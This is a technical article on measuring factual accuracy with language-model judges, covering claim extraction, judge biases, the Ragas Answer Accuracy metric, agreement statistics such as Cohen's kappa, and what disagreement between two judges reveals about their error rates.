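# Scoring factual accuracy with two model judges, and the disagreement that a single judge hides

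## How a model judge scores factual accuracy, and why some pipelines use two

Language models produce false statements as fluently as true ones, and developers want to measure how often the statements are false. Checking them by hand is slow. For *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026), two postgraduate students took around ten hours to extract and check some 120 statements from ten model answers about research papers. So developers and researchers mostly use another language model, called the judge. It gives a verdict, such as correct, partly correct or incorrect, on a whole answer or on each claim (a single checkable statement) in it. The accuracy score is the share of answers or claims that the judge accepts. People still grade a sample themselves, mainly to check the judge.

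Model judges make errors, and two judges given the same claims sometimes return different verdicts. A pipeline with one judge produces a single score that cannot show this disagreement, so some pipelines use two.

### From an answer to a score

HalluHard, a benchmark by Fan and colleagues, has 950 opening questions on law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming, and it uses a typical scoring pipeline. An extraction model first lists the claims in an answer that pair a citation with some content. For example, an answer might claim that SimpleQA, a well-known set of short factual questions, covers time-sensitive knowledge, and cite the paper that introduced it. For each claim, a planning model writes search queries. Each round of search returns five candidate sources, and the planner stops when it has enough evidence or after five rounds. The pipeline then downloads the most promising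 pages and PDFs in full, cuts them into blocks and passes on the most relevant, up to roughly 1,500 words.

The judge, in this case GPT-5-mini, then decides whether the cited work exists and whether it supports the claim. The SimpleQA paper exists, but the benchmark's designers asked for answers that do not change over time. The paper therefore does not support the claim, and the judge labels it a "hallucination". Fan and colleagues calculate the hallucination rate by dividing the number of hallucinated claims by the number that the pipeline could extract and verify. If an answer has twelve such claims and three fail, the hallucination rate is 25 percent and the accuracy score is 75 percent.

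Errors can arise before the judge gives a verdict, while the answer is being split into claims. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, give the example of a sentence about a podcast on electric vehicles, in which the host's free-market views clashed with John Smith's support for government regulations. An extractor may shorten this to "John Smith supports government regulations". The search may then find Smith opposing regulation in health care, and the true sentence is marked false. There is also no clear point at which to stop splitting. A sentence saying that California and New York banned plastic bags contains two claims, or several more if one counts "California exists". Trivial claims are nearly always true, so an extractor that produces many of them raises the accuracy score even though the answer hasn't changed. Claimify,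 the extractor that Metropolitansky and Larson propose, drops any sentence whose meaning readers would probably not agree on. It dropped between 2.4 and 5.4 percent of sentences for this reason, depending on the model running it.

The search step can also cause scoring errors. SAFE, an earlier pipeline that many studies still use, judges claims from the snippets on a search results page. Fan and colleagues point out that the judge is never shown support that sits in a table or a footnote, so it can label a true claim unsupported.

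When a question has one indisputable short answer, the judge doesn't need to extract claims or search for evidence. It receives the question, a reference answer and the model's response, and grades the response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. Judges rarely differ on these grades. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys* (2026), a Gemini 2.5 Pro judge and a GPT-5 judge agreed on 98.2 percent of 4,160 responses. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) used two much smaller judges, from the Qwen and gpt-oss families, which also agreed on correctness for 98.2 percent of the replies that both treated as attempts. Judges have more room to disagree about claims from long answers, because they must decide how much support is enough.

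### What a second judge is for

One reason to use two judges is to offset known biases. A judge with position bias changes its verdict when the same texts appear in a different order. A judge with length bias, or verbosity bias, favours longer and more confident answers, even inaccurate ones. A judge with self-preference scores answers from its own model family higher. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) found self-preference in all four families tested, in contests where judges chose between two answers. Lagonsin (2026), in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*, summarises Google guidance that lists these biases and advises teams to run at least two different models on the same output.

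These biases are hard to tell apart in practice. *The Coin Flip Judge* (Yagubyan, 2026) found that GPT-4o-mini, choosing between two responses, favoured the first on 21 of 29 questions. But GPT-4o-mini had also written one response in every pair, and Yagubyan acknowledges that self-preference may account for part of the result.

Averaging two judges' scores reduces a bias only to the extent that the judges do not share it. If judge A adds four points to the score of any model from its own family and judge B adds none, the average is still two points too high. If both judges score long answers too high, the average for those answers will also be too high.

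Using two judges also helps average out random variation, since a judge can return different verdicts on the same text from one run to the next. The mean of two verdicts varies less than a single verdict. FACTS Grounding (Google DeepMind, 2024), which tests whether answers stay within a document that the user supplies, averages the scores of several judge models to produce its final score.

The third reason matters most here, because disagreement between two judges warns of errors that a single judge's scores would hide. If two judges differ on 10 percent of claims, and each claim has one right verdict, then at least one judge is wrong on at least 5 percent of all the claims. In the *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), disagreement among three judges came from consistent differences in strictness. Averaging the scores of a strict judge and a lenient one is therefore a compromise between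 two standards, and running both again would not bring their scores together.

Disagreements between judges can also expose an unclear grading rule. *Frame-Guided Synthetic Claim Generation for Automatic Fact-Checking Using High-Volume Tabular Data* (2026) used a Qwen3 judge and included Llama 3.3 specifically to reduce same-family bias. Llama often marked a claim false if it rounded a number at all, and the researchers rewrote the prompt to permit minor rounding. Most of the claims that Qwen3 marked false also involved rounding, although the procedure for writing the claims had allowed it.

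### Four arrangements that go by the name "two judges"

| Arrangement | What differs between the two verdicts | What a disagreement can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| The same model, run twice | Chance in how the model generates text | Unstable verdicts |
| The same model, with two prompts | Chance, plus the wording or the order of the texts | Sensitivity to the prompt; position bias |
| Two models of one family | Size or generation | Faults peculiar to one of the models |
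| Two models from different developers | Training data, training methods and provider | Self-preference and other faults of a family |

Yagubyan measured the first three arrangements on the same 29 tasks, in which two OpenAI models each judged between two good responses. Over fifty identical runs, an average of 13.6 percent of verdicts differed from the majority verdict on the same question. Setting the temperature, which controls randomness in the output, to zero cut the figure to 2.8 percent for GPT-4o-mini but only to 7.9 percent for GPT-4.1-mini. A second prompt with the same meaning changed the majority choice in 5 of 20 cases. The two models' majority verdicts over fifty runs agreed on 22 of the 29 questions. The study is small and tests preferences between responses of similar quality, which is about the hardest case for a judge. On its few knowledge questions, the verdicts flipped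 less than 5 percent of the time. Still, the results show that the arrangements measure different things. A pipeline that runs one model twice at temperature zero may find almost no disagreement even though its verdicts depend heavily on the choice of model.

Another drawback of using two runs is that they can tie. The Ragas evaluation library lets users repeat a yes-or-no check and take the majority result. The code reproduced in Ragas' *Metrics* changes a request for two runs to three to avoid ties.

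A different developer's model is the strongest of the four, though its advantage is modest. In *SynthAVE*, Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026) had models from seven families check statements about products against the sellers' descriptions, each with three prompts. A vote among three families with one prompt each was right 91.8 percent of the time, compared with 89.9 percent for a vote among one model's three prompts. Changing the model therefore helped about two percentage points more than changing the prompt.

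When both judges give the same wrong verdict on an item, comparing their verdicts cannot reveal the error. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how far judges' mistakes coincide, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means that the mistakes fall on exactly the same items. The figure was 0.42 for leading models from different developers and 0.40 for Gemini models paired with one another, so using different developers added almost no independence. Pairing a leading model with a small open-weight one lowered the figure to 0.07, but the small judges were right only about two-thirds of the time, against roughly nine times in ten for the leading models. Many disagreements in such a pair will therefore be the weaker judge's mistakes. These judges were choosing the better of two responses, and the results may differ for verdicts on single claims.

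So agreement between judges is weak evidence that they are correct. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right* (Ding, 2026) traces some of this agreement to shared bias and memorised shortcuts. Using the same evidence also leads judges to agree. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise* (2026), ten judges received identical packets of evidence, and on 26 of 215 claims at least seven of them declined to give a definite verdict. A second judge that works from the first one's evidence tests only the verdict step. To test the search as well, it would have to run its own search.

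### The Answer Accuracy metric in Ragas

Ragas offers a widely available example of the second arrangement. Its Answer Accuracy metric compares a response with a reference answer by sending two prompts to one model. According to Ragas' *Nvidia Metrics*, each prompt returns 4 for an exact match, 2 for a partial match or 0 for an inaccurate or irrelevant response, and the second prompt swaps the roles of response and reference. Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025), in *Judge's Verdict*, who used the metric to compare 54 judges with human annotators, explain the design as a way to reduce position bias and make the result more robust. With S₁ and S₂ for the two ratings, the calculation is

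score = ½ × (S₁/4 + S₂/4)

Two ratings of 4 give a score of 1. Two ratings of 2 give ½ × (0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5, and a rating of 4 and a rating of 0 give ½ × (1 + 0) = 0.5. The score is therefore the same whether both prompts yield a rating of partly right or one yields a perfect match and the other a complete failure.

For a single response, only a score of 0.5 is ambiguous, because scores of 0 and 1 require equal ratings and scores of 0.25 and 0.75 require ratings one step apart. Across a whole test set, the average can hide how much the two ratings disagree. A set of a hundred responses has an accuracy score of 0.5 if all of them receive 2 and 2, if all of them receive 4 and 0, or if fifty receive 4 and 4 and fifty receive 0 and 0. The pipeline already had both ratings before it averaged them, so keeping them would have required no further call to the model.

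Nor does the score show how many ratings went into it. If one rating is invalid, Ragas uses the other alone.

The prompts differ in more than order. PyTorch Geometric's *Source code for torch_geometric.llm.models.llm_judge* contains an adaptation of the same system, which it credits to Titericz, with both prompts in full. One tells the judge to give a 4 if the user's answer is fully contained in the reference and equivalent to it, while the other uses the phrase "entirely consistent" with the reference. The second prompt also puts the model's response in the slot for the reference and the reference in the slot for the user's answer. It reverses the order of the slots too, so the model's response comes first in both prompts. This version is a poor test of position bias in the strict sense because it changes the labels but not the positions.

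The swap can produce a disagreement even without bias. Suppose the reference is "1879" and the response is "14 March 1879, in Ulm". The response contains everything in the reference, plus details the reference lacks. Judges asked whether one contains the other may well give different ratings in the two directions, and each rating would be defensible.

The same code also parses both ratings, and it checks for a 4 anywhere in the reply before checking for lower numbers. A reply of "2 out of 4" would be scored as 4 under either prompt, so two such replies would produce matching but incorrect ratings.

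### The case for one judge

The cost of a second judge depends on the pipeline. The second judge adds a verdict for every claim, but both judges can share the extraction and the search. Scarinci and colleagues paid $290.50 for 267,246 verdicts, so one more pass over their 12,726 products would have cost about $14 on average. Using a leading model to read long evidence for every claim in a large test would cost far more.

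A second judge can also add errors of its own if it runs on a prompt refined for the first. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys* examined disagreements between Gemini and GPT-5 and found that Gemini usually had the better label, an unsurprising result because the prompt had been refined for Gemini. A second judge can also fail to answer. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise*, only five of the ten judges completed every task, and the others failed on as many as 22 of 293 claims. A pipeline therefore needs a rule for missing verdicts as well as for conflicting ones.

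On some tasks, a second judge would find few errors that the first missed. In *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026), two people labelled 400 short answers that a Gemini 2.5 Flash judge had already graded. Chance-corrected agreement, where 1 is perfect, was 0.95 between the two people, and 0.97 and 0.93 between the judge and each of them. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found that the best single judge matched or beat a panel of nine on harder tests of reasoning about text. A team with one strong judge may therefore do better to spend its money on human labels than on another model, and it will need some labels anyway to know which judge is best.

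Using one judge also keeps scores comparable over time. A developer who has graded five successive models with the same judge and prompt can rank them even if the judge is too strict, provided that it is equally strict with all five. Self-preference, a judge's tendency to favor answers from its own model family, still biases every comparison between that family and the rest. Adding a second judge for the sixth model makes the new scores incomparable with the earlier ones unless the developer regrades the old answers, and it doubles the number of outside models that a provider might alter or withdraw.

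## The mathematics of disagreement between two judges

Suppose that two judges, A and B, each accept or reject the same 200 claims. Four counts summarise how their verdicts line up.

| | B accepts | B rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A accepts | 174 | 10 | 184 |
| A rejects | 6 | 10 | 16 |
| Total | 180 | 20 | 200 |

A's accuracy score is 184 out of 200, or 92 percent, and B's is 90 percent, so the score gap is 2 points. The judges differ on 16 claims, or 8 percent, though a reader who saw only the scores might guess that they differ on about 2 percent.

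### Mean absolute disagreement and the score gap

Mean absolute disagreement is the average size of the difference between two judges' verdicts on the same items. If a and b are the verdicts on one item and n is the number of items,

disagreement = (1/n) × Σ |a − b|

For yes/no verdicts, an acceptance counts as 1 and a rejection as 0. The difference between the two judges' scores on each item is then 0 or 1, so the average difference is the share of items on which they disagree. This share equals one minus raw agreement, which is 92 percent in the example.

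The score gap comes from the same differences with their signs left on. Ten differences of +1 and six of −1 add up to +4, and 4 out of 200 is 2 points. Auerbach and Sobel (2026), in *Measuring Public Institutions and their Agents*, derive the link between the two measures for human judges in the US immigration courts. In the terms used here,

disagreement = score gap + 2 × (share of claims that only the stricter judge accepts)

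or 2 + 2 × 3 = 8 percent. Each claim that only B accepts cancels one that only A accepts, and so removes two disagreements from the score gap. The gap equals the disagreement only when the stricter judge accepts nothing that the other rejects.

Readers can therefore learn little about disagreement from two published scores. With scores of 92 and 90 percent on 200 claims, the judges could disagree on as few as 2 percent of claims or as many as 18 percent. The higher figure occurs if they never reject the same claim, so that their 16 and 20 rejections make 36 disputed claims. Auerbach and Sobel argue that earlier researchers missed this point when they saw that some judges granted asylum more often than others and inferred widespread disagreement. Two judges who each grant half of their cases may agree on every case or on none. Only one judge hears each asylum case, so the true agreement is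 hard to establish. A pipeline with two model judges has both verdicts for every claim, so the disagreements can be counted directly.

For graded verdicts, disagreement on a claim is the difference between the two ratings divided by the range of the scale, so it again runs from 0 to 1. The Ragas ratings of 0, 2 and 4 have a range of 4, so a 4 against a 2 is a disagreement of 0.5. If two judges differ by one step on 32 of 200 claims, the mean absolute disagreement is 8 percent, the same as if they gave opposite verdicts on 16. The share of exact matches distinguishes the two cases. Some measures square the differences, as Auerbach and Sobel do for continuous ratings. Squaring doesn't change the result for yes/no verdicts, but it reduces a half-scale difference from 0.5 to 0.25, so the 32 one-step differences give a mean of 4 percent.

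The result also depends on whether scores are averaged before or after the subtraction. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared six model judges with twelve human raters. It averaged each panel's scores on an item, subtracted one average from the other, and divided by the range, as above. Averaging first cancels opposite differences between individual raters, so the result can be far smaller than the typical difference between one model and one person.

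### Cohen's kappa and its relatives

Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce. If A and B accepted claims at random, at their own rates of 92 and 90 percent, both would accept 82.8 percent of claims and both would reject 0.8 percent. They would agree on 83.6 percent without reading anything. Kappa is the share of the remaining distance to perfect agreement that the judges actually cover:

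κ = (0.92 − 0.836) / (1 − 0.836) ≈ 0.51

So the judges have a raw agreement of 92 percent but a kappa that seems mediocre. Kappa is low because both judges accept nearly every claim. In the variations below, the judges always disagree on 16 of 200 claims.

| Both accept | Only A | Only B | Neither | Scores of A and B | Score gap | Disagreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 174 | 10 | 6 | 10 | 92%, 90% | 2 points | 8% | 0.51 |
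| 92 | 10 | 6 | 92 | 51%, 49% | 2 points | 8% | 0.84 |
| 184 | 10 | 6 | 0 | 97%, 95% | 2 points | 8% | −0.04 |
| 174 | 16 | 0 | 10 | 95%, 87% | 8 points | 8% | 0.52 |
| 184 | 0 | 16 | 0 | 92%, 100% | 8 points | 8% | 0 |

The bottom row is the best argument for using kappa. Judge B accepts every claim, so its verdicts do not separate accurate claims from inaccurate ones. Raw agreement is still 92 percent, but kappa is zero.

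Published studies also report low kappa alongside high agreement. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) reports a kappa of −0.11 for ratings that were identical 78.6 percent of the time and never differed by more than a point. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (Kowalska, Holz and colleagues, 2026) describes a veterinary case in which two examiners graded the left eyes of 60 dogs and agreed on 53. Only one of those 53 was a "no", and kappa was 0.18. When the researchers rebalanced the agreed cases to 27 of one grade and 26 of the other and kept the seven disagreements, kappa rose to 0.77.

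In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) think that raw agreement makes judges look better than they are and that kappa should be the main measure. They compared 21 model judges with human labels. On MT-Bench, where a judge picks the better of two answers or calls a tie, the best judge had raw agreement of 84.9 percent and a kappa of 0.51. Chance probably explains only part of that difference, because the raw figure leaves out pairs that people called ties, while kappa apparently includes them. Norman and colleagues describe the labels as balanced across the three options, which would put chance agreement at about one third. A kappa of 0.51 would then correspond to raw agreement of about 67 percent on the full set.

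Auerbach and Sobel reject kappa for their purpose. They see no reason to compare two judges against random, independent verdicts when both judges read the same case and respond to the same evidence. They also point out that a pair of judges with a lower kappa may agree more often than a pair with a higher one. For a factual accuracy score, disagreement gives the number of verdicts that would change if one judge replaced the other. Kappa is better for checking whether the judges pick out the same claims as false, but it is hard to interpret without both judges' acceptance rates. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports raw agreement alongside the chance-corrected figures for this reason.

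Some researchers replace kappa when verdicts are very uneven. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) reports two substitutes, PABAK and Gwet's AC1, which make different assumptions about chance. On the 200 claims they come to 0.84 and 0.90. For yes/no verdicts PABAK is just twice the raw agreement minus one, so it adds no information. A more useful addition is to calculate agreement separately for acceptances and rejections, as Kowalska and colleagues suggest. For rejections the formula is

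2 × (both reject) / (A's rejections + B's rejections) = 20 / 36 ≈ 56%

The corresponding figure for acceptances is 96 percent. The judges agree well on which claims are right but poorly on which are wrong, even though the purpose of the scoring is to find the wrong ones.

Two other coefficients appear often in this literature. Krippendorff's alpha is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, which is calculated from all the judges' pooled verdicts. It works with more than two judges, graded scales and missing verdicts. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, reports an alpha of 0.68 for factual correctness in question answering. The intraclass correlation is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between items rather than from differences between judges or noise. Li and colleagues use the version for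 absolute agreement, which falls when one judge is consistently stricter. A constant difference in strictness does not lower an ordinary correlation, so if B always gives exactly one point less than A, their scores still correlate perfectly.

On the 200 claims, kappa, alpha and the single-judge intraclass correlation are all 0.51. For two judges with yes/no verdicts, reporting all three therefore adds little. The intraclass correlation for the average of the two judges' verdicts is higher, at 0.68, because averaging removes some noise.

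### Claims, answers and whole test sets

A pipeline can compare verdicts on single claims, scores for whole answers or scores for the entire test, and the disagreement shrinks at each step up. If every answer contains the same number of claims,

score gap ≤ answer-level disagreement ≤ claim-level disagreement

Each round of averaging lets opposite differences cancel and cannot create new ones.

Suppose the 200 claims come from 20 answers of ten claims each. The six claims that only B accepts might fall in six different answers, each with one claim that only A accepts. The two judges then agree on the score of each of those answers. The other four disputed claims fall in four other answers, where the judges' scores differ by 10 points, so the answer-level disagreement averages 2 percent over the 20 answers. If no answer contains disputed claims of both kinds, nothing cancels and the answer-level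 figure is 8 percent. The claim-level figure is 8 percent in both cases. In the first case, the same verdicts give 2 percent disagreement at one level and 8 percent at the other, so a report must name the level.

The ordering can fail when answers contain different numbers of claims. For example, if the judges disagree on the only claim in one answer and agree on all nine claims in another, they disagree on 10 percent of claims, but the average disagreement per answer is 50 percent. Weighting each answer by its number of claims restores the ordering.

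If the pipeline accepts an answer only when every claim in it passes, the judges can disagree on a much larger share of answers than of claims. For example, if the ten claims that both judges reject are all in one answer and 16 other answers contain one disputed claim each, judge A accepts 13 of the 20 answers and judge B accepts nine. They disagree on 16 answers, or 80 percent, but on only 8 percent of the claims.

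Pooling different topics or benchmarks can hide just as much disagreement. In the study by Li and colleagues, the panel of model judges looked highly reliable over all the pooled items, but the judges' agreement dropped sharply on the open-ended benchmarks, where quality is more a matter of opinion.

### What disagreement implies about error

Agreement between judges is reliability, and agreement with a known right answer is validity. For yes/no verdicts there is an exact link between the two. Assume that each claim has one right verdict. On a disputed claim, exactly one judge is wrong. On an agreed claim, either both are right or both are wrong. Counting up the mistakes gives

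A's error rate + B's error rate = disagreement + 2 × shared errors

where shared errors are the share of claims on which both judges give the same wrong verdict.

In the example, the two judges' error rates must add up to at least 8 percent, so they average at least 4 percent. If people checked the 184 agreed verdicts and found 12 wrong, shared errors would be 6 percent of all claims, and the error rates would add up to 20 percent and average 10 percent. The average could be as high as 96 percent, but only in the unrealistic case that every agreed verdict is wrong. The disagreement rate therefore sets a minimum for the average error rate but no useful maximum. Shared errors are common enough to matter. The two judges in *CulturalRiddles* (2026) had about two-thirds of their errors in common.

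Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety*, builds a formal logic on this asymmetry. If two experts disagree on a test, they cannot both have a perfect score, but if they agree on everything, no pair of scores is ruled out. Corrada-Emmanuel compares alarms based on this logic to smoke alarms, which go off without identifying the cause, and recommends that anyone who publishes an answer key made by disagreeing experts state what the disagreement implies about the experts' competence. Human experts on MT-Bench agree with one another about 80 percent of the time. By the floor above, two experts who agree that often cannot both have accuracy above about 90 percent.

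Shared errors add the same amount to both judges' error rates, so the difference between those rates depends only on the disputed claims. People can therefore find out which judge did better on this test by labeling just the 16 disputed claims. If A is right on nine and B on the other seven, A's error rate is exactly one point lower than B's. These labels are not enough to calculate either judge's error rate, which also depends on the 184 agreed verdicts.

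With three or more possible verdicts, the sum in the identity becomes a minimum, because two judges can disagree and both be wrong. If one judge rates a partly correct claim "correct" and the other rates it "incorrect", each is off by half the scale. The floor still holds because the two judges' distances from the truth always add up to at least the distance between their verdicts.

The weak point is the assumption that each claim has one right verdict. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, argue that many items have no single correct label, because the item or the grading rule is ambiguous. If a reasonable reader could defend either verdict on ten of the 16 disputed claims, we can be sure a judge made a mistake only on the other six, and the minimum average error rate falls from 4 percent to 1.5 percent.

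### Why two judges cannot recover their own error rates

The table of verdicts from two judges on one set of claims doesn't contain enough information to calculate the judges' accuracy. It has four counts, but they must add up to 200, so only three are free to vary. Even if we assume that the judges err independently once the truth of a claim is fixed, there are five unknowns: the share of claims that are true, and for each judge the rate at which it accepts false claims and the rate at which it rejects true ones.

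Two very different situations produce exactly the same table in expectation:

| | Both judges too lenient | Both judges too strict |
|---|---|---|
| True claims | 84% | About 95% |
| Mistakes on true claims | None | A rejects 3.3%, B rejects 5.4% |
| Mistakes on false claims | A accepts 50%, B accepts 37.5% | None |
| A's overall error rate | 8% | About 3% |
| B's overall error rate | 6% | About 5% |

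In the lenient case, 168 claims are true and 32 are false. Both judges accept all 168 true claims. A also accepts 16 of the false claims, and B accepts 12. If their errors are independent, six false claims are accepted by both. This gives 174 claims accepted by both judges, 10 by A alone, 6 by B alone and 10 by neither. The strict case fits these counts equally well, but the tested model's accuracy differs by 11 points between the two cases, and a different judge is better in each.

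Epidemiologists have the same problem when they have two imperfect tests for a disease and cannot be certain who is infected. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* (Lewis and Torgerson, 2012) explains two standard solutions. The first is to use three tests on one population, which gives seven free numbers for seven unknowns. The second is to use two tests on two populations. Each population gives three free numbers, so there are six for the six unknowns: two rates of disease and two error rates for each test. A pipeline could copy these designs by adding a third judge, or by running its two judges on answers from two different models.

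The assumptions are hard to meet, though. *Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations* lists three for the two-population design. The populations must have different rates of disease, each test must work equally well in both, and the tests must err independently of each other given the true state of the animal. The first is a problem for two leading models with similar accuracy, because the method performs very poorly when the rates are close. The second fails if a judge scores models from its own family more generously. The third is doubtful for almost any pair of language models. Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges, so the ten provided roughly as much information as 3.5 independent judges.

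Allowing for correlated errors adds unknowns, and Lewis and Torgerson note that each one uses up a degree of freedom. Two judges scoring two sets of answers provide only enough degrees of freedom for the model without correlated errors. Human labels are the more direct remedy, though a researcher can also get estimates by assuming a plausible range for some of the unknowns in advance. Those estimates partly reflect the assumptions.

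### When rankings survive

A developer who only wants to know which of several models is most accurate may not need their true scores. In *LLMs Judging LLMs*, Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2025) worked out when the verdicts of imperfect judges determine the true ranking, even though they don't determine the scores.

For yes/no verdicts, one judge is enough to rank models if it is better than random and has the same error rates for every model it grades. Suppose it accepts 98 percent of true claims and 30 percent of false ones. A model whose claims are 90 percent true would score 91.2 percent, and a model whose claims are 80 percent true would score 84.4 percent. Both scores are too high and the gap shrinks from 10 points to 6.8, but the order is right.

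Assuming fixed error rates means assuming that a judge does not favor its own answers. Vossler and colleagues show that the ranking can still be recovered if a judge behaves differently only when it grades itself, but recovering it requires at least two judges and four models. This requirement is a more specific reason to use a second judge than the usual appeal to robustness.

With three or more grades, the guarantee no longer holds, even for a judge that treats every model alike. Suppose a judge marks 200 answers from each of two models and gives half a point for a partly correct answer.

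| | Correct | Partly correct | Incorrect | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X, as judged | 80 | 80 | 40 | 60% |
| Model Y, as judged | 100 | 40 | 60 | 60% |
| X, if the judge marks one in five correct answers down to partly correct | 100 | 60 | 40 | 65% |
| Y, if the judge does the same | 125 | 15 | 60 | 66.25% |
| X, if the judge marks one in five incorrect answers up to partly correct | 80 | 70 | 50 | 57.5% |
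| Y, if the judge does the same | 100 | 25 | 75 | 56.25% |

Model Y is better if the judge is too strict at the top of the scale, and model X is better if the judge is too lenient at the bottom. The verdicts fit both explanations, and collecting more of them would not show which is correct. Averaging several judges doesn't remove the problem either.

How much this matters depends on how close the models are. Vossler and colleagues had two deliberately modest judges, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, grade 19 models on three benchmarks, and used existing verdicts for two more. They then recalculated the rankings while letting each judge's behaviour vary more and more from model to model. The new rankings correlated above 0.95 with the originals on three of the five benchmarks, but the correlation fell to 0.86 on Omni-MATH, a set of hard mathematics problems, and to 0.77 on MMLU Pro, a multiple-choice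 test marked right or wrong. Rankings can therefore change even with yes/no grading when a judge's error rates differ between models.

Ordinary error bars leave out this uncertainty because they are calculated as if the judge were correct. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, the 95 percent intervals from averaging the two judges contained only 13 percent of the models' true ranks, while intervals that allowed for unknown judge quality contained 89 percent.

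### Reliability statistics borrowed from test theory

Psychologists have long calculated the reliability of exams from a single sitting, without correct marks to check the examiners against, and some researchers now apply the same statistics to model judges. Zhu (2026) argues in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* that the results mostly describe the answers and the checklist.

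Zhu constructed 210 short science answers, each with a checklist of ten elements it might contain, so the correct verdict on every element was known. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged the answers and returned usable verdicts for 180. Zhu calculated KR-20, a coefficient that measures how consistently the items in a test rank the people who take it. It was 0.5223 for the judge's verdicts, 4.72 percent of which were wrong, and 0.5231 for the error-free verdicts. The 0.52 therefore can't be read as the judge's reliability, because a judge that made no errors would have scored almost the same.

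The near match is partly luck, because this judge's errors clustered in a way that raised the coefficient. KR-20 divides the variation in the verdicts among the answers, the checklist elements and a remainder. With any single judge and prompt, nothing about the judge varies, so KR-20 cannot attribute any of the variation to the judge. In simulations with the error rate held at 4.72 percent, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending only on how much the answers differed in quality. Two other statistics that look like estimates of a judge's accuracy also scored error-free verdicts well below the maximum.

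The study used one judge on artificial answers to 15 questions, two of which dropped out, so its error rate should not be applied to other pipelines. The argument about what KR-20 can measure does not depend on that error rate. A second judge supplies part of the missing variation, but a coefficient calculated from two judges still depends on the claims being judged. In the tables above, kappa ranged from −0.04 to 0.84 with the same number of disagreements because the share of accepted claims changed.

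Zhu recommends publishing any such coefficient with a description of the answers, the value it would have if every verdict were correct, and the rates of false acceptance and false rejection. Those two rates were much more informative than the coefficient. The judge accepted 10.4 percent of the elements that were absent and rejected 0.1 percent of those that were present, so nearly all its errors made the answers look better than they were.

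### What a report of disagreement should contain

The four counts should come first, because a reader can calculate both scores, the score gap, the disagreement and kappa from them. For graded verdicts, the equivalent is a table of every combination of grades. *ragR* (2026), a software package for evaluating answers drawn from retrieved documents, sets a good example by reporting the average difference with its sign next to the average absolute difference. A report also needs:

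- the level of the comparison (claim, answer or whole test), the number of claims per answer and any weighting;
- the range of the scale, and whether the pipeline averaged any scores before comparing them;
- what differed between the judges, including the model, the prompt and the evidence, and how the pipeline treated missing verdicts;
- results for each topic or benchmark as well as the pooled figure;
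- a margin of error that takes whole answers as the unit, since claims from one answer tend to stand or fall together.

Even if the 200 claims were independent, a disagreement rate of 8 percent would have a wide 95 percent confidence interval, about 5 to 13 percent. The 2-point score gap does not establish that A is the more lenient judge, because 16 fair coin flips would split at least as unevenly as the ten-to-six split in the disputed claims fairly often.

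Estimating the judges' error rates requires human labels for both disputed and agreed claims. For the 200 claims, people could label all 16 disputed claims and a random 50 of the 184 agreed ones. If three of those 50 verdicts were wrong, shared errors would be about 5.5 percent of all claims, and the judges' average error rate would be about 9.5 percent, more than twice the 4 percent floor implied by their disagreements.

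## Studies in which several judges grade the same answers

In studies that compare judges with one another without human labels, some pairs agree about half the time and others more than 99 percent of the time. Much of this range comes from differences in the tasks and in how agreement is counted, so an agreement rate from one study rarely applies directly to another pipeline.

### Verdicts on facts

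Lenz runs a fact-checking service to which users submit claims. Jordanov, Yordanov and Jordanova (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, gave 1,000 of these claims to five frontier models and asked for one of five verdicts: True, Mostly True, Mixed, Mostly False or False. The models were Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6-Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and Perplexity's Sonar Deep Research, and each ran its own web search. All five models gave the same verdict on 37 percent of the 997 claims with five usable verdicts.

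Unanimity among five judges is hard to reach on a five-point scale. One model dissented from the majority on 246 claims, two dissented on 274, and no verdict had a majority on 112. On average, a pair of models gave the same verdict on 63.5 percent of claims, ranging from 49 percent for Gemini and Sonar to 76 percent for Gemini and Grok. Two of these judges used in a pipeline would therefore disagree on roughly a quarter to a half of the claims, depending on the pair.

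Most of the disagreements were small. On 400 of the 632 disputed claims, the verdicts furthest apart were only one step apart on the scale, such as True and Mostly True. On the other 232, or 23 percent of all claims, they were at least two steps apart, including 34 claims that one model rated True and another rated False. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.77, just under the 0.80 that researchers usually want before they rely on such ratings.

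The five models disagreed most about partly true claims. When at least three of them chose True, all five did so 54 percent of the time, and the rate for False was 51 percent. The rate was only 5 percent for Mostly True, 7 percent for Mixed and 11 percent for Mostly False. Partly true claims may be harder to judge. The models also seem to use the labels differently, since Gemini rated 83 percent of claims either True or False and Sonar only 43 percent.

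These habits would have a large effect on an accuracy score. If only True counts as accurate, the score ranges from 32 percent with Sonar as the judge to 60 percent with Gemini. If Mostly True also counts, the range narrows to between 60 percent with Sonar and 73 percent with Grok. GPT-5.6-Sol and Gemini would then both accept about 67 percent, even though they chose different labels for 39 percent of the claims.

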